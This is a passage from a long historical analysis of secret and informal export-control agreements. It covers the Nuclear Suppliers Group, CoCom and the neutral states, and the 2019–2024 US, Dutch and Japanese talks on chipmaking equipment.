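| The group would become another CoCom | No formal institution to enforce decisions |
| New rules would upset existing contracts | Decisions not retroactive as a general rule, though special cases might come up |
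| France would suffer for staying out of the NPT | No discrimination by other suppliers on that ground |
| American licensing rules and CoCom policy hampered French exports | Separate bilateral talks on both |

Washington gave up little by agreeing to confidentiality, since it had wanted a quiet meeting from the start. Promising common agreement was a much larger concession because it gave France a veto.

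The bilateral talks were a form of side payment. France wanted looser CoCom treatment of reactor sales to the Soviet bloc, easier terms for French firms that licensed American designs, and a change in the rules on uranium left over from Soviet enrichment. In September 1975 David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council staff told Kissinger that the French would to some extent regard American movement on these requests as payment for attending (*Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*). They did not know whether concessions would also change France's position in the talks. An initiator that makes concessions to get a holdout to attend may have to make more to get its agreement.

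### The price of consensus

The seven governments met secretly in London on 23 April 1975. They broadly agreed that a buyer should promise not to make nuclear explosives, accept safeguards on what it bought, protect it physically, and pass the same conditions on to anyone it resold to. They disagreed about reprocessing plants and uranium enrichment plants, the two routes to bomb material. Several governments wanted "full-scope" safeguards, which cover every nuclear facility in the buyer's country. France would accept safeguards only on the exports, which would let a buyer run a home-built plant without inspection.

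West Germany generally backed France. Elliott and Lodal reported after the meeting that the remaining governments, whatever their own views, would not accept stricter terms than France would. The Americans therefore wrote their next draft around the strongest conditions they thought France could accept. By September, British officials believed that four of the seven suppliers favoured full-scope safeguards and that two more would go along if France did. Kissinger still declined to back Canada, their strongest advocate, even though the original American proposals had contained much the same idea.

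Elliott and Lodal explained that the United States could probably isolate France and West Germany on the issue but had little leverage over either. Isolating them would also break the assurances to France and might end the talks. They admitted that the agreement then in sight would permit West Germany's deal with Brazil and French reprocessing sales to Pakistan and South Korea. This was awkward because people outside the talks had learned of them and expected the suppliers to stop such exports. In October the Financial Times published an account of the negotiations, and British and American officials worried that they would lose French cooperation as a result, according to *Pages 53-59 from FCO 66758* (2023).

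In November 1975 the suppliers finished their guidelines, which were common policies for each government to carry out under its own laws, not a treaty. The guidelines required safeguards on listed exports and asked for "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States had proposed requiring suppliers to take part in running such plants, but the guidelines made this optional. French officials had predicted that the group would produce the least common denominator, and George Vest, the State Department official who led much of the work, had conceded that this was the nature of such activities.

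Even so, accepting the French terms was probably right. A year earlier, American officials had not known whether France would apply any safeguards. If France had refused to join stricter guidelines, West Germany would probably have refused too, and those two governments were the ones selling the most worrying plants. The promise of consensus kept the dispute over the Pakistani plant out of the group, but Washington pressed France bilaterally, and France later agreed to cancel the plant.

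The veto did more damage after President Carter took office in 1977 and reversed Kissinger's approach by pushing for full-scope safeguards. France talked of withdrawing. The Soviets planned to attack the French and West Germans for blocking progress, and also threatened to leave. The American delegation went into the September meeting mainly hoping to keep the group together, according to the State Department's *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1977). It left with a clause that allowed further review of safeguards but set no deadline, because France did not want to be isolated at another meeting.

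The full group did not meet again until 1991. Stewart attributes the gap mainly to France's refusal, but also finds that the Carter administration had shifted its attention to a separate international study of reprocessing. Meanwhile, nobody had dealt with dual-use items. As early as 1976, Britain had signs that Pakistan was buying inverters, ordinary industrial devices that can also power the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Because the group was not meeting, British officials turned to individual governments in 1978. They started with five countries whose firms they believed made inverters, including the United States and West Germany, then approached six whose firms they thought might make them. They did not approach a third set, including the Soviet Union and India, whose firms could perhaps have made inverters too. The resulting controls were slow and uneven. The group adopted full-scope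 safeguards only in 1992, as France was joining the NPT.

### How the group looked from outside

The first seven members agreed the guidelines before admitting anyone else, so they didn't have to negotiate them among sixteen countries. In 1976 they admitted more countries from both sides of the Cold War, and by September 1977 the group had 15 members. Each addition raised the question of whom to admit next. For instance, the members decided against inviting Australia as a uranium supplier because South Africa, Niger and Gabon could have claimed a place on the same ground. The Americans had also feared that new members would want to renegotiate the guidelines. In 1977 they insisted that new members be approved unanimously, so that nobody could block stricter rules by adding countries that opposed them.

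Secrecy made the exclusion look worse. NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear 'club' to plan control of technology*, a September 1977 news report, described top-secret meetings of a group whose existence officials did not at first admit. Developing countries had long been suspicious, and some of the group's own members, including the Dutch and the Swedes, were uneasy. Members of the US Congress also complained about the secrecy.

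The State Department would have preferred to wait until the guidelines included full-scope safeguards. It accepted publication partly because critics of the "secret cartel" probably imagined rules stricter than the real ones. The members agreed that nobody would publish until all were ready and the chairman was satisfied with each government's covering letter. They delivered the letters on 11 January 1978, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, published the text in February as *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978).

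Publication had a drawback inside the group. Joseph Nye, who ran non-proliferation policy for Carter, had warned the British that publishing and enlarging would help France argue that the work was complete. Publication did not end the suspicion either. In 1997 the members were still explaining, in a long paper sent to the agency, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Australia* (1997), that the group did not limit supply, coordinate marketing or decide licence applications together.

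### Two governments settle first: July 1954

An initiator can also settle its differences with one strong partner and then take a joint position to everyone else. The United States and Britain did this in July 1954, while negotiating how far to shorten CoCom's lists of embargoed goods. Harold Stassen, who ran the American foreign aid agency, met Peter Thorneycroft, Britain's trade minister, from 3 to 7 July. They settled almost every disputed item and put off one, rolling mills, until December.

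The two governments met openly. American embassies had already told the other members that Thorneycroft was coming, and there was a press statement. But the two governments controlled the order in which others learned the results. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France*, a telegram sent just after the talks, sets out that order in detail.

France came next. Once the position was final, the American and British delegates in Paris would present its details together. Before that, either government could tell the French in general terms about the progress, if it stressed that everything was tentative. The other members would get a general account only after the joint approach to France. If they asked sooner, they would hear that the talks had produced some tentative solutions, which the two governments were reviewing.

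All this had to happen quickly because CoCom's senior body was due to meet on 19 July, twelve days after the talks ended. A joint approach made it harder for France to play London off against Washington, but it also presented France with a nearly finished package. In 1975 the French had much more chance to shape what they were joining. The smaller members had the least chance to do so in 1954. A government that learns of a deal last may reasonably conclude that its views did not matter.

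The two governments also agreed what to say in public. Any announcement would stress that the new system was tighter and easier to enforce, and that some controls were increasing as others were relaxed. This was selective but not false, since only six of the items still in dispute before the talks came off the lists altogether, and more than 40 went under embargo. Stassen and Thorneycroft wanted the other members to say the same.

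Britain did not yet have transaction controls, which cover deals that a country's traders arrange in strategic goods located abroad. It was willing to introduce them alone when the shorter list took effect, if the Americans felt strongly about it, but this was to stay between Washington and London. Both governments preferred to use the absence of British controls as leverage to make the other members police goods passing through their own ports, which would work only if those members did not know that Britain was prepared to go first.

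This secret was riskier than the confidentiality that France asked for in 1975, which protected a member of the group from critics outside it. Here two members were hiding their real position from the rest while asking for their cooperation. If the others had found out, they would have had good reason to doubt the next joint proposal. The State Department nevertheless put the secret in the same telegram as everything else. It sent the telegram to the embassy in Paris, with copies to twelve other embassies, eleven of them in capitals whose governments were not supposed to know.

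## Choosing the form of the agreement: CoCom and the neutral states

Once governments have settled what to restrict, they have to choose the form of their agreement, which affects how quickly they can act, whose approval they need and what they can later deny. CoCom, whose embargo lists Stassen and Thorneycroft were shortening in 1954, had no treaty or charter, and probably no founding document of any kind, yet its members ran a common embargo for 44 years. Several neutral governments followed much of that embargo under even looser arrangements.

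### Four forms of agreement

The simplest form is an oral understanding. Officials can reach one in a few weeks without a parliamentary vote, and either government can deny it afterwards. But the two sides may come to remember different terms, with no text to settle the disagreement.

A written, non-binding agreement fixes the terms, as the nuclear suppliers' guidelines did in 1975. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (Raanan, 1991), a law review article about CoCom, explains that a government that breaks such an agreement faces no claim for reparations or other judicial remedy. Governments may still comply because they want the others to keep complying. But a written agreement is harder to deny than a conversation, because one leaked copy proves that it exists.

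Governments can also adopt parallel national measures without admitting to any coordination, as the Dutch and Japanese did in 2023. These rules bind companies, which an understanding between ministers can't do by itself. But any government can repeal its own rule without breaking its word, unless it has also promised the others to keep it.

A treaty binds governments under international law. In most democracies the parliament has to approve it, so ministers have to defend it in public. UN members would also struggle to keep a treaty secret, because Article 102 of the UN Charter requires them to register their treaties for publication. A government can't invoke an unregistered treaty before the International Court of Justice.

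| Form | Speed | Deniability | Parliamentary approval | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral understanding | Weeks | High | None | None in law |
| Written non-binding text | Weeks or months | Lower, because a copy can leak | Usually none | None in law, but breaches are easier to prove |
| Parallel national measures | Fast under existing powers | The rules are public, but the link between them is deniable | Only for new legislation | Strong against companies, none between governments |
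| Treaty | Often years | Almost none | Usually necessary | Binding between governments, but companies still answer to national law |

Governments often combine these forms. CoCom rested on an oral understanding. Its members kept written lists that had no legal force, and each enforced them through its own law.

### How CoCom began

In March 1948 the United States began to require individual licences for all its exports to Europe, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It needed European governments to restrict the same goods so that their suppliers would not replace the American ones. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, reconstructs what followed.

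American, British and French officials first agreed on the general direction, then held secret talks with other European governments. Several of these governments doubted that the embargo was legal, and many were pursuing neutral policies that it seemed to threaten. The Berlin crisis and the first Soviet atomic test made agreement more urgent. The governments settled the framework in November 1949, and CoCom started work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, and Japan in 1953.

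OTA doubted that the founders had ever written the agreement down. Most likely they made a "gentlemen's agreement", under which each government would follow licensing rules that all of them had accepted. The members did record their procedures, which Raanan found in footnotes to the embargo lists. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* also describes notes, special rules and established practice that had developed around the lists.

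Raanan argued that CoCom had in effect become a binding treaty. The members had relied on each other's compliance for so long that a member renouncing the agreement might face estoppel, a legal rule that stops a party from reversing a position others have relied on. This seems doubtful, because a government making that claim would have had to prove the terms of an agreement that some members did not officially recognise. Pressure from other members, above all the United States, better explains why members complied, and Raanan also gave this as a reason.

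### Lists, vetoes and exceptions

CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and dual-use industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which had three parts. The first was a full embargo, the second limited the quantities members could sell, and the third covered goods they could sell freely as long as they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

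According to an estimate that OTA reproduced, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It shrank from 265 items to 170 between March and August 1954, the summer of the US-British talks, and to 118 by July 1958. By March 1976 it had risen to 149. Two researchers compiled the counts from published national lists and private interviews, because CoCom published nothing. The counts are a rough guide to strictness, since one entry might cover a single alloy and another a whole class of computers.

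Every decision had to be unanimous, so any member could veto removing old controls as well as adding new ones. The members relaxed this slightly for items that Western firms had used commercially for at least five years. A proposal to remove controls on such an item passed automatically unless another member filed a counterproposal.

CoCom's main source of flexibility was the exception request. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which could take the case to Paris, where delegates met every week. The other members were supposed to answer within 18 days. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, a more than tenfold increase even after adjusting for the rise of about 80% in US consumer prices. But Raanan notes that approved exceptions in 1971–75 came to less than 1% of CoCom countries' sales to the embargoed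 countries.

Outright refusals were rare. In 1977 the members turned down 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. Governments tended not to submit requests they expected to lose, so the low refusal rate doesn't show that the members would approve almost anything. The United States was also one of the largest users of the system. American firms generated about two in five requests, largely because they led the world in computers, which made up 63% of the value of approved exceptions that year.

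American officials also caused most of the delays. The US General Accounting Office looked at 76 requests from 1977 and found that American delegates often could not explain why their government was taking so long. Some foreign businessmen concluded that Washington was holding up their sales to help American competitors, while others blamed its bureaucracy. Because no reasons were published for any decision, they had no good way to find out which explanation was right.

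A government could override a CoCom refusal by declaring that a sale was in its national interest. A State Department official told OTA that members had done this about 12 times in 30 years. More often they kept an awkward case away from the committee, or raised it directly with other governments at a high level, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China. CoCom could not stop them. It depended on exporters to report their sales honestly and on governments to forward the applications.

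### Why the members wanted secrecy

Publicity might have forced some members to leave CoCom, either because of pressure at home or because its controls conflicted with their own laws. Raanan reports that European governments feared criticism from the left for joining an American embargo, while American governments feared criticism for tolerating weak European and Japanese controls. Open meetings would therefore have given each side a reason to take a harder line in front of its own voters, the trap that Leventoglu and Tarar described.

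West German officials told OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation. National parliaments would have to ratify the change, so governments would have to justify the embargo in open debate. Some members, notably France, would refuse to acknowledge the organisation.

The precautions were still in place in the 1980s. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* (Kempe and Lachica, 1984), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that CoCom's headquarters, in an annex of the US embassy in Paris, had no nameplate or telephone directory entry, and that the staff headed off calls to the delegates.

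The embargo list itself was barely a secret. Members had to put it into national law, and some published control lists that were virtually identical to it. The United States also marked which items on its own list it controlled alone and which it controlled with its allies, so anyone could work out CoCom's industrial list by removing the items that only the United States controlled. Soviet buyers could presumably do this as easily as OTA could.

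Secrecy did more to protect the bargaining, as it does in the Wassenaar Arrangement. It hid which governments had broken the rules, and because ministers did not acknowledge the organisation, they seldom had to defend it. Secrecy also kept some officials ignorant. When a British ambassador asked London for information about CoCom in 1975, the diplomat in charge of export controls recommended a highly critical 1968 book by the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, who had no access to confidential government papers. Jensen-Eriksen found the exchange in the British archives (*No room for neutrality?*, 2019).

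### The disputes of 1984

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration tried to reverse the long relaxation of the embargo. It asked CoCom to consider a list of 100 items, mostly for tighter control, and the members spent several years arguing about them. Kempe and Lachica described some of the quarrels:

- The West Europeans doubted that there was any point in controlling robotics, which they said was already widespread.
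- The British and Japanese argued that Moscow could buy personal computers over the counter in Singapore, Hong Kong, Sweden or Austria.
- The Americans wanted to stop West Germany from selling an advanced diesel engine, because Soviet tanks and submarines were underpowered.

William Root, a State Department official who had resigned the year before, complained that Washington damaged its credibility by opening with unrealistic demands and then bargaining them down. He thought this was especially harmful in an organisation whose agreements worked only if members followed them willingly. In July 1984 the members compromised on computers. They lifted controls on most 8-bit personal computers, kept the ban on 32-bit models and agreed their first rules on software.

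The United States had also wanted to give CoCom treaty status. It dropped the idea after West European delegates warned that their parliaments would not approve an organisation that limited national control over exports. The West Germans had told OTA much the same five years earlier, and American officials had generally agreed then.

A treaty would probably have added little. Each member would presumably have insisted on keeping its veto, and any penalties for companies would still have come from national law. A treaty might have made it harder for a government to bypass the committee unnoticed, but that would have given governments another reason to reject it. If even one parliament had publicly voted it down, CoCom could easily have ended up weaker than it was without a treaty.

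### Switzerland: an agreement without a text

Switzerland and Sweden, which had stayed out of the Second World War, could undercut the embargo because they could make many of the goods that CoCom members were refusing to sell. Czechoslovak authorities were already trying to get round the controls through both countries. Neither would join CoCom, because they considered membership incompatible with neutrality. In 1949 the Swiss warned American diplomats that if their talks became known, Switzerland would have to deny flatly that it meant to cooperate.

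The Swiss first tried to satisfy Washington with measures of their own. In January 1951 they introduced import certificates to control re-exports. They also offered to hold sales of strategic goods to a "normal" level, so that Swiss firms would not profit from other countries' restraint. Britain and France found this sufficient, but the United States did not, and in April it blocked 40 Swiss requests for American goods, according to Klaus Ammann's chapter in *East-West Trade and the Cold War*, edited by Eloranta and Ojala (2005). In June the Swiss reintroduced controls on strategic goods and invited an American delegation to Bern, partly to avoid appearing to act only under pressure. The Swiss called the meetings conversations, while the Americans insisted on negotiations.

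Jean Hotz, head of the Swiss government's trade division, led the Swiss side, and Harold Linder of the State Department led the American side. *The Minister in Switzerland (Patterson) to the Secretary of State* (Patterson, 1951), a telegram from the US legation, records the opening offer. The Swiss proposed to sell the Soviet bloc about $5 million of embargoed goods a year in new orders, the 1949–50 average. They would also fulfil existing contracts, worth about $6 million in 1951. Linder's team calculated that exports in 1951 could then be nearly twice the supposedly normal level, which was itself well above the 1947–48 average of $3 million. The Swiss figures also left out CoCom's original embargo list, but included quotas for nickel and diamonds, which Switzerland did not produce.

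The next meeting went badly, according to Patterson's second telegram of 1951, which has the same title. Linder said he wanted no exports at all, and the Swiss answered that an embargo was "impossible". They urged him to reach a settlement based on the incomplete figures. The Americans replied that they could not buy a horse when they could examine only one end of it. Then Heinrich Homberger, who represented Swiss industry, asked what would happen to Switzerland's applications for American export licences. Linder said he could not possibly recommend them under the circumstances. The meeting broke up, and later that day the Swiss asked for another.

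The two sides reached the Hotz-Linder agreement on 23 July, three weeks after the talks began, and did not write it down. The Swiss agreed to cut their sales of goods on the main embargo list from a "normal" to an "essential" level, and Linder accepted that they could still export in justified cases. The limits turned out not to matter very much, because over the following year Swiss firms used only half of their allowance for embargoed goods (4.2 million of 8.4 million francs) and less than a sixth of their allowance for goods under quantity limits. Ammann thinks the firms had lost interest in the East because they could get better terms elsewhere.

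Because the agreement was unwritten, Switzerland could preserve its neutrality on paper, as the historian Sacha Zala told Wong Sak Hoi in *Five events that shaped contemporary Swiss-American relations* (2024). The Swiss kept up this appearance for decades. The CIA's *Switzerland* (1987), a study of Swiss export law by the agency's lawyers, explains that Swiss policies had to look self-initiated. By then the Swiss had copied CoCom's list into their own regulations and were checking buyers at American request. But they did not let American officials make the checks, and they refused to consult Washington about particularly sensitive exports, arguing that this would amount to CoCom membership.

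Because of that refusal to consult, American officials had little chance to object to a particular machine before it left Switzerland. This mattered because the agreement limited the value of Swiss exports but not how advanced they were, so a few very sensitive machines could fit within the limit.

It is even unclear how long the agreement lasted, since it was oral and there is no expiry clause to check. Jensen-Eriksen writes that the Swiss government ended it in September 1954, after CoCom had relaxed its own embargo, although Switzerland continued to restrict trade. The CIA study treats the 1951 agreement as still in operation in 1987, with limits that the two sides occasionally adjusted for inflation. The Swiss may have dropped the stricter "essential" limits and returned to "normal" ones, the term used in the CIA study.

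Exposure seems to have done the arrangement little harm. Adler-Karlsson had discussed the neutrals' role in 1968, and André Schaller published a book about Hotz-Linder in 1987, while the controls were still in force. Later debate has mostly been about whether the agreement violated Swiss neutrality. Schaller thought it did not. Ammann disagrees, but considers the question irrelevant because Switzerland had never been economically neutral.

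### Sweden: a promise to keep Washington informed

Sweden took part in the first multilateral talks, in Paris in January 1949, before it declined to join. Its representative, the future UN secretary-general Dag Hammarskjöld, suggested extending the legal category of contraband, which Sweden already controlled, to cover embargoed goods, and a Swedish law did so that December. In another chapter of Eloranta and Ojala, Niklas Stenlås and Mikael Nilsson describe how Sweden presented this policy differently to each side. It stressed the content of its controls to Western governments, because that was close to CoCom's, and the form to the East, because Sweden had joined nothing and did not officially discriminate against anyone. Sweden would sign no formal treaty, but it would inform Washington of the policy it had independently chosen.

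This did not protect Swedish companies. From April 1950 the United States withheld or delayed export licences, and the pressure increased after the Korean War began. In October the Swedes agreed to stop re-exports of Western strategic goods. Early in 1951 the US ambassador, Walton Butterworth, told Hammarskjöld that case-by-case assurances were no longer enough.

The two men concluded the Stockholm agreement on 15 June 1951. Sweden agreed to avoid selling listed goods to the East where possible, prevent re-exports of listed American goods and keep the embassy informed. In return, it could keep its existing trade agreement with the Soviet Union until 1952. Stenlås and Nilsson call it a treaty that both men signed, while Jensen-Eriksen calls it an unofficial agreement, a description Sweden had good reason to prefer.

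The ball-bearing maker SKF was willing to give up more trade than the Swedish government wanted. A quarter of its exports went to Eastern Europe, and SKF estimated that 90% of those were types under embargo. American officials had told the Swedish government that Soviet tanks in Korea contained SKF bearings. The company doubted this, but it feared an American blacklist and offered to give up the embargoed sales, apart from orders it had already taken. CoCom's members had not yet agreed among themselves to embargo ball bearings. Polish buyers who failed to get bearings from neutral Sweden later bought them from NATO countries.

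The Swedish government told companies to refuse Eastern orders for listed goods unless it had approved the sale, and to hide the real reason from customers by claiming that they lacked capacity or raw materials. This excuse probably worked well enough for one order, but a customer who heard it from several firms might have become suspicious.

In 1952 the United States declared Sweden eligible to buy American military equipment, and in 1962 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on weapons. By then the aircraft of Sweden's air force, a symbol of the country's independence, relied on American technology.

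The Swedish government ended its commitment to CoCom's rules in December 1967. It knew that Adler-Karlsson's book would reveal the arrangement the following year, shortly before an election, and it wanted to forestall criticism. The United States immediately began to review Swedish licence applications more slowly and strictly. The two sides then found a substitute that restored the government's formal neutrality but made individual Swedish companies directly answerable to the United States. The companies signed letters of assurance, promising to follow American rules, to ask Washington before re-exporting anything and to account for their American goods on demand. American officials could inspect their compliance in Sweden.

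Another disadvantage of staying outside CoCom was that neutral governments had to keep proving they were reliable, and each faced Washington more or less alone. Denmark, as a member, could join with other small countries to block American proposals, and it seems to have had a more independent trade policy than Sweden. Danish and Norwegian officials did at least pass the Swedes information about CoCom's discussions. But the neutrals also kept more of their trade. They supplied roughly half of the goods that non-communist countries sold to communist Europe during the Korean War, and still close to 40% at the end of the decade.

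### Austria and Finland

Austria and Finland had less freedom to make even an informal agreement. Soviet troops occupied part of Austria until 1955. Finland shared a long border with the Soviet Union and sold a fifth to a quarter of its exports to communist countries. CoCom's members treated both countries partly as risks and partly as partners, letting them buy goods for normal peacetime use but watching the shipments closely in case any were sent on to the Soviet bloc.

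American and Austrian officials in Vienna set up an informal joint system in 1948 to stop strategic goods from reaching the Soviet bloc. It depended on the Austrian government's ability to follow imports and exports closely, which the government lost when it liberalised trade in December 1955.

Finland made no agreement with the United States, official or unofficial. American diplomats instead built relationships with a few officials and industrialists, and gradually came to trust that Finland was not re-exporting Western technology. Finland openly refused to stop selling its own tankers and copper to the Soviet Union. CoCom removed many such goods from its lists in 1954 and 1958, which resolved most of the disagreement.

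Finland could do this because its trade with the Soviet Union was never liberalised as Austria's was. Every sale needed a permit under agreed quotas, and the central bank handled every payment, so Finnish officials could stop a re-export without mentioning CoCom. Jensen-Eriksen (2019), in *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War*, found in the Finnish archives that officials told the US embassy in 1986 that the system existed to monitor the quotas and the share of Finnish content in the goods. This explanation was both true and convenient. Because Finland had no agreement that could leak, it had better deniability than Switzerland or Sweden.

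The Finnish approach was hard to maintain in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted firmer guarantees. American officials warned Austria in 1984 that without tighter controls it would be left with "pastries and 1950s machinery", and Austria eventually gave in. That same year Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind much of the new policy, delayed a Finnish order for missile night sights to press Finland to adopt a system of controls like Sweden's. Finland tightened its rules on goods in transit but would not adopt the full system.

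By then the Finnish foreign ministry was leaving much of the matter to companies. In 1981 it had allowed its Washington embassy to stop defending Finnish firms' licence applications, so that nobody could hold the government responsible if a firm broke American rules. Nokia, which sold telephone exchanges to the Soviet Union, limited the American parts in its equipment and conducted its own diplomacy through its chief executive, Kari Kairamo, who cultivated both Perle and a senior KGB officer in Helsinki.

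It is unclear how well all this worked. American officials repeatedly told the Finns in the mid-1980s that there was no substantial leakage through Finland. But in 1979 the Finnish security police had suggested that substantial amounts of embargoed technology were getting through, partly with the help of smaller firms that had less to lose than Nokia.

### How much was secrecy and how much was American power

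CoCom's founders had strong reasons to listen to Washington. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2 billion and this trade had grown to about $2.5 billion. Under the Battle Act, the United States threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, but it never did so.

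CoCom's members stayed in it through the late 1950s, when it should have fallen apart if aid had been all that held it together. But they more than halved the embargo list between March 1954 and July 1958. This suggests that American money affected how strict the embargo was more than whether there was one, though the end of the Korean War and the easing of East-West tension may also explain the shorter list. OTA went too far in thinking that American leverage had disappeared by 1979. French firms still complained about needing American re-export licences, and in the 1980s the threat of losing American technology influenced both Austria and Sweden.

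The two agreements of 1951 show more clearly what secrecy could do by itself. Washington had been willing to keep Swiss and Swedish cooperation quiet since 1949, and some people in the neutral states did want to help. A British official suspected that the Swiss were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians", and many Finnish industrialists were firmly anti-communist. Yet neither Switzerland nor Sweden gave a general commitment until the United States held back goods that their industries needed.

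Sweden's decision in 1967 is the best evidence that secrecy mattered too. The United States could still delay licences, and did so at once. But exposure had become almost certain, and the Swedish government withdrew, much as the hypothetical ally did once the chance of exposure was too high. The easing of the Cold War probably made the decision easier, so the book may not fully explain it. Swedish companies, which had no policy of neutrality to defend and still needed American parts, accepted the American terms one by one.

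## A worked example: the chip-equipment talks of 2019 to 2024

Between 2018 and 2024 the United States repeatedly asked the Netherlands and Japan to stop supplying chipmaking equipment to China. Sometimes it asked only in private, and sometimes it published a rule of its own first. The official records will probably stay closed for decades, so most of the detail comes from journalists citing anonymous sources, and officials have confirmed only parts of it.

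### One machine and a licence that lapsed

SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in April 2018, according to a Nikkei story summarised in the South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports*. The Dutch government licensed the sale that year. It was still courting Chinese technology companies, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte gave Huawei an award in 2018 for its contribution to the Dutch economy, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*.

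The fullest account of what followed is Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020 and based mostly on unnamed sources. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US law would cover the machine if its American content exceeded 25%, so the Commerce Department audited the machine, but one source said the American content fell short of that level.

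The United States therefore had to rely on persuasion. The two governments held at least four rounds of talks, with some meetings at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. In June 2019 Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, visited the Netherlands and urged Rutte to stop the sale. In public he asked allies only not to endanger "our shared security interest", and did not mention chip equipment. On 18 July Rutte went to the White House, where officials gave him a classified intelligence report on what could follow if China got the technology.

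By then the licence had already expired, unused, on 30 June. The Dutch foreign ministry normally considered renewals within eight weeks, but it issued nothing in that time, and ASML did not ship the $150 million machine. Since the government had not formally refused, it had no decision to defend. Its spokeswoman could decline to discuss individual cases, and ASML could truthfully say that the ministry was still processing its request.

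This kept the matter quiet for about four months. Nikkei reported the delayed shipment on 6 November, and Reuters described the American campaign two months later. The ministry's public database of licences helped reporters because they could look up the expiry date.

China's ambassador, Xu Hong, then told a Dutch financial newspaper that relations would suffer if trade became politicised, according to DutchNews (2020). His American counterpart, Pete Hoekstra, told the same paper that Washington had made its view of the technology "very clear to the Dutch". He added that friends did not have to threaten each other, according to NL Times' *Dutch ASML-technology should not go to China, says American ambassador* (2020). Any Dutch decision would now look like a choice between the two countries, which gave the Dutch a good reason not to make one, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

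Because nobody announced a decision, later accounts disagree about when the Dutch made it and even about who did. Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* says Rutte agreed after he saw the intelligence report in July. IEP Bocconi says the Americans convinced him before the licence expired in June. Reuters supports the later date. A Fortune article attributes the ban to American rules, although the United States had no rule in 2019 that could have blocked the machine's export.

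### Why Washington moved first in October 2022

The Biden administration privately pressed the Dutch and Japanese to also restrict DUV immersion machines and other equipment. It began well before 7 October 2022, when it published its own controls without them. Three weeks later Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, took questions about this at CNAS, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

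Estevez said he had not given the talks more time because the rule was ready and Washington was willing to go alone "as a down payment". The allies had kept telling him that the United States needed to have "skin in the game". This was a reasonable demand. American toolmakers had kept selling to China after ASML lost its EUV sale, so a private assurance that they would share the cost was worth little.

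Speed was the other reason, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, so every month of negotiation let more machines through.

Moving first had some less obvious benefits. The published rule told the allies exactly what Washington wanted. Estevez said he expected them to put the same controls on tools for making logic chips at 14 nanometres and below, and on tools for the corresponding memory chips. The rule also came with a long official explanation of how advanced chips help China to develop nuclear weapons and missiles. CSIS thought this was partly for Dutch readers. Article 4 of the EU's export control regulation lets a member state require a licence for an unlisted item that may contribute to such weapons, and the Dutch cabinet could use it without a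 vote in parliament or in Brussels. (The Dutch letter of March 2023 in fact cited other articles, on public security and human rights.)

The risk was backfilling, in which foreign firms would replace the sales that American firms had to give up. Estevez said that the 11 or so types of tool on the new American list had no foreign competitors, but he accepted that ASML or Tokyo Electron could develop competing tools in time. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. With American firms shut out, the Chinese market might have been attractive enough to pay for the research, and the United States would then have strengthened its own competitors. Alper and Freifeld (2022) reported that the administration was already facing criticism for failing to get the allies to join.

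Publication also made it harder for the allies to agree without seeming to obey the United States. In November, Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, said the Netherlands would probably introduce some controls by itself but needed more time (South China Morning Post, *Dutch minister says can’t blindly follow US diktat*). In January, Rutte said he did not feel under pressure "at all" and was talking from a position of sovereignty (iTnews Asia, *Dutch PM Rutte denies US pressure over chip exports*). Both had to assert Dutch independence because the American rule was public and anyone could compare a future Dutch rule with it.

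In its October rule, Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips but held back from applying it to foreign chipmaking machines. Estevez said that allies with similar controls would get an exemption, and that he wanted to use the rule judiciously. When a Financial Times reporter asked whether he had given the allies a deadline, he declined to describe the talks and said that the United States did not approach allies "in a coercive manner". But the Dutch and Japanese had just seen the rule stop Taiwanese factories from making advanced chips for Chinese customers.

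Some governments may even have preferred that the United States impose the controls. Estevez said of the chip restrictions that he thought some countries liked the United States "to be the bad guy" because it gave them an excuse. A government that wants a control but fears Chinese retaliation can disclaim responsibility if Washington imposes it, but Washington then decides on licences for that country's companies.

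### The deal of 27 January 2023

The talks were never very secret. In October Estevez said he expected a deal "in the near term", and in December Bloomberg reported that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed in principle. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, then confirmed that discussions had taken place. Nishimura, Japan's trade minister, confirmed that he had discussed export controls with the American commerce secretary. He refused to say more because these were "diplomatic exchanges", according to Reuters' *U.S. consults with Japan, Netherlands on chip restrictions as China pushes back* (2022).

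President Biden raised the subject with Japanese prime minister Fumio Kishida and with Rutte when each visited Washington in January. Two days after his visit, Rutte told Bloomberg he was "fairly confident that we will get there". The story, which the South China Morning Post ran as *US China tech war*, also quoted unnamed people who expected a deal by the end of the month.

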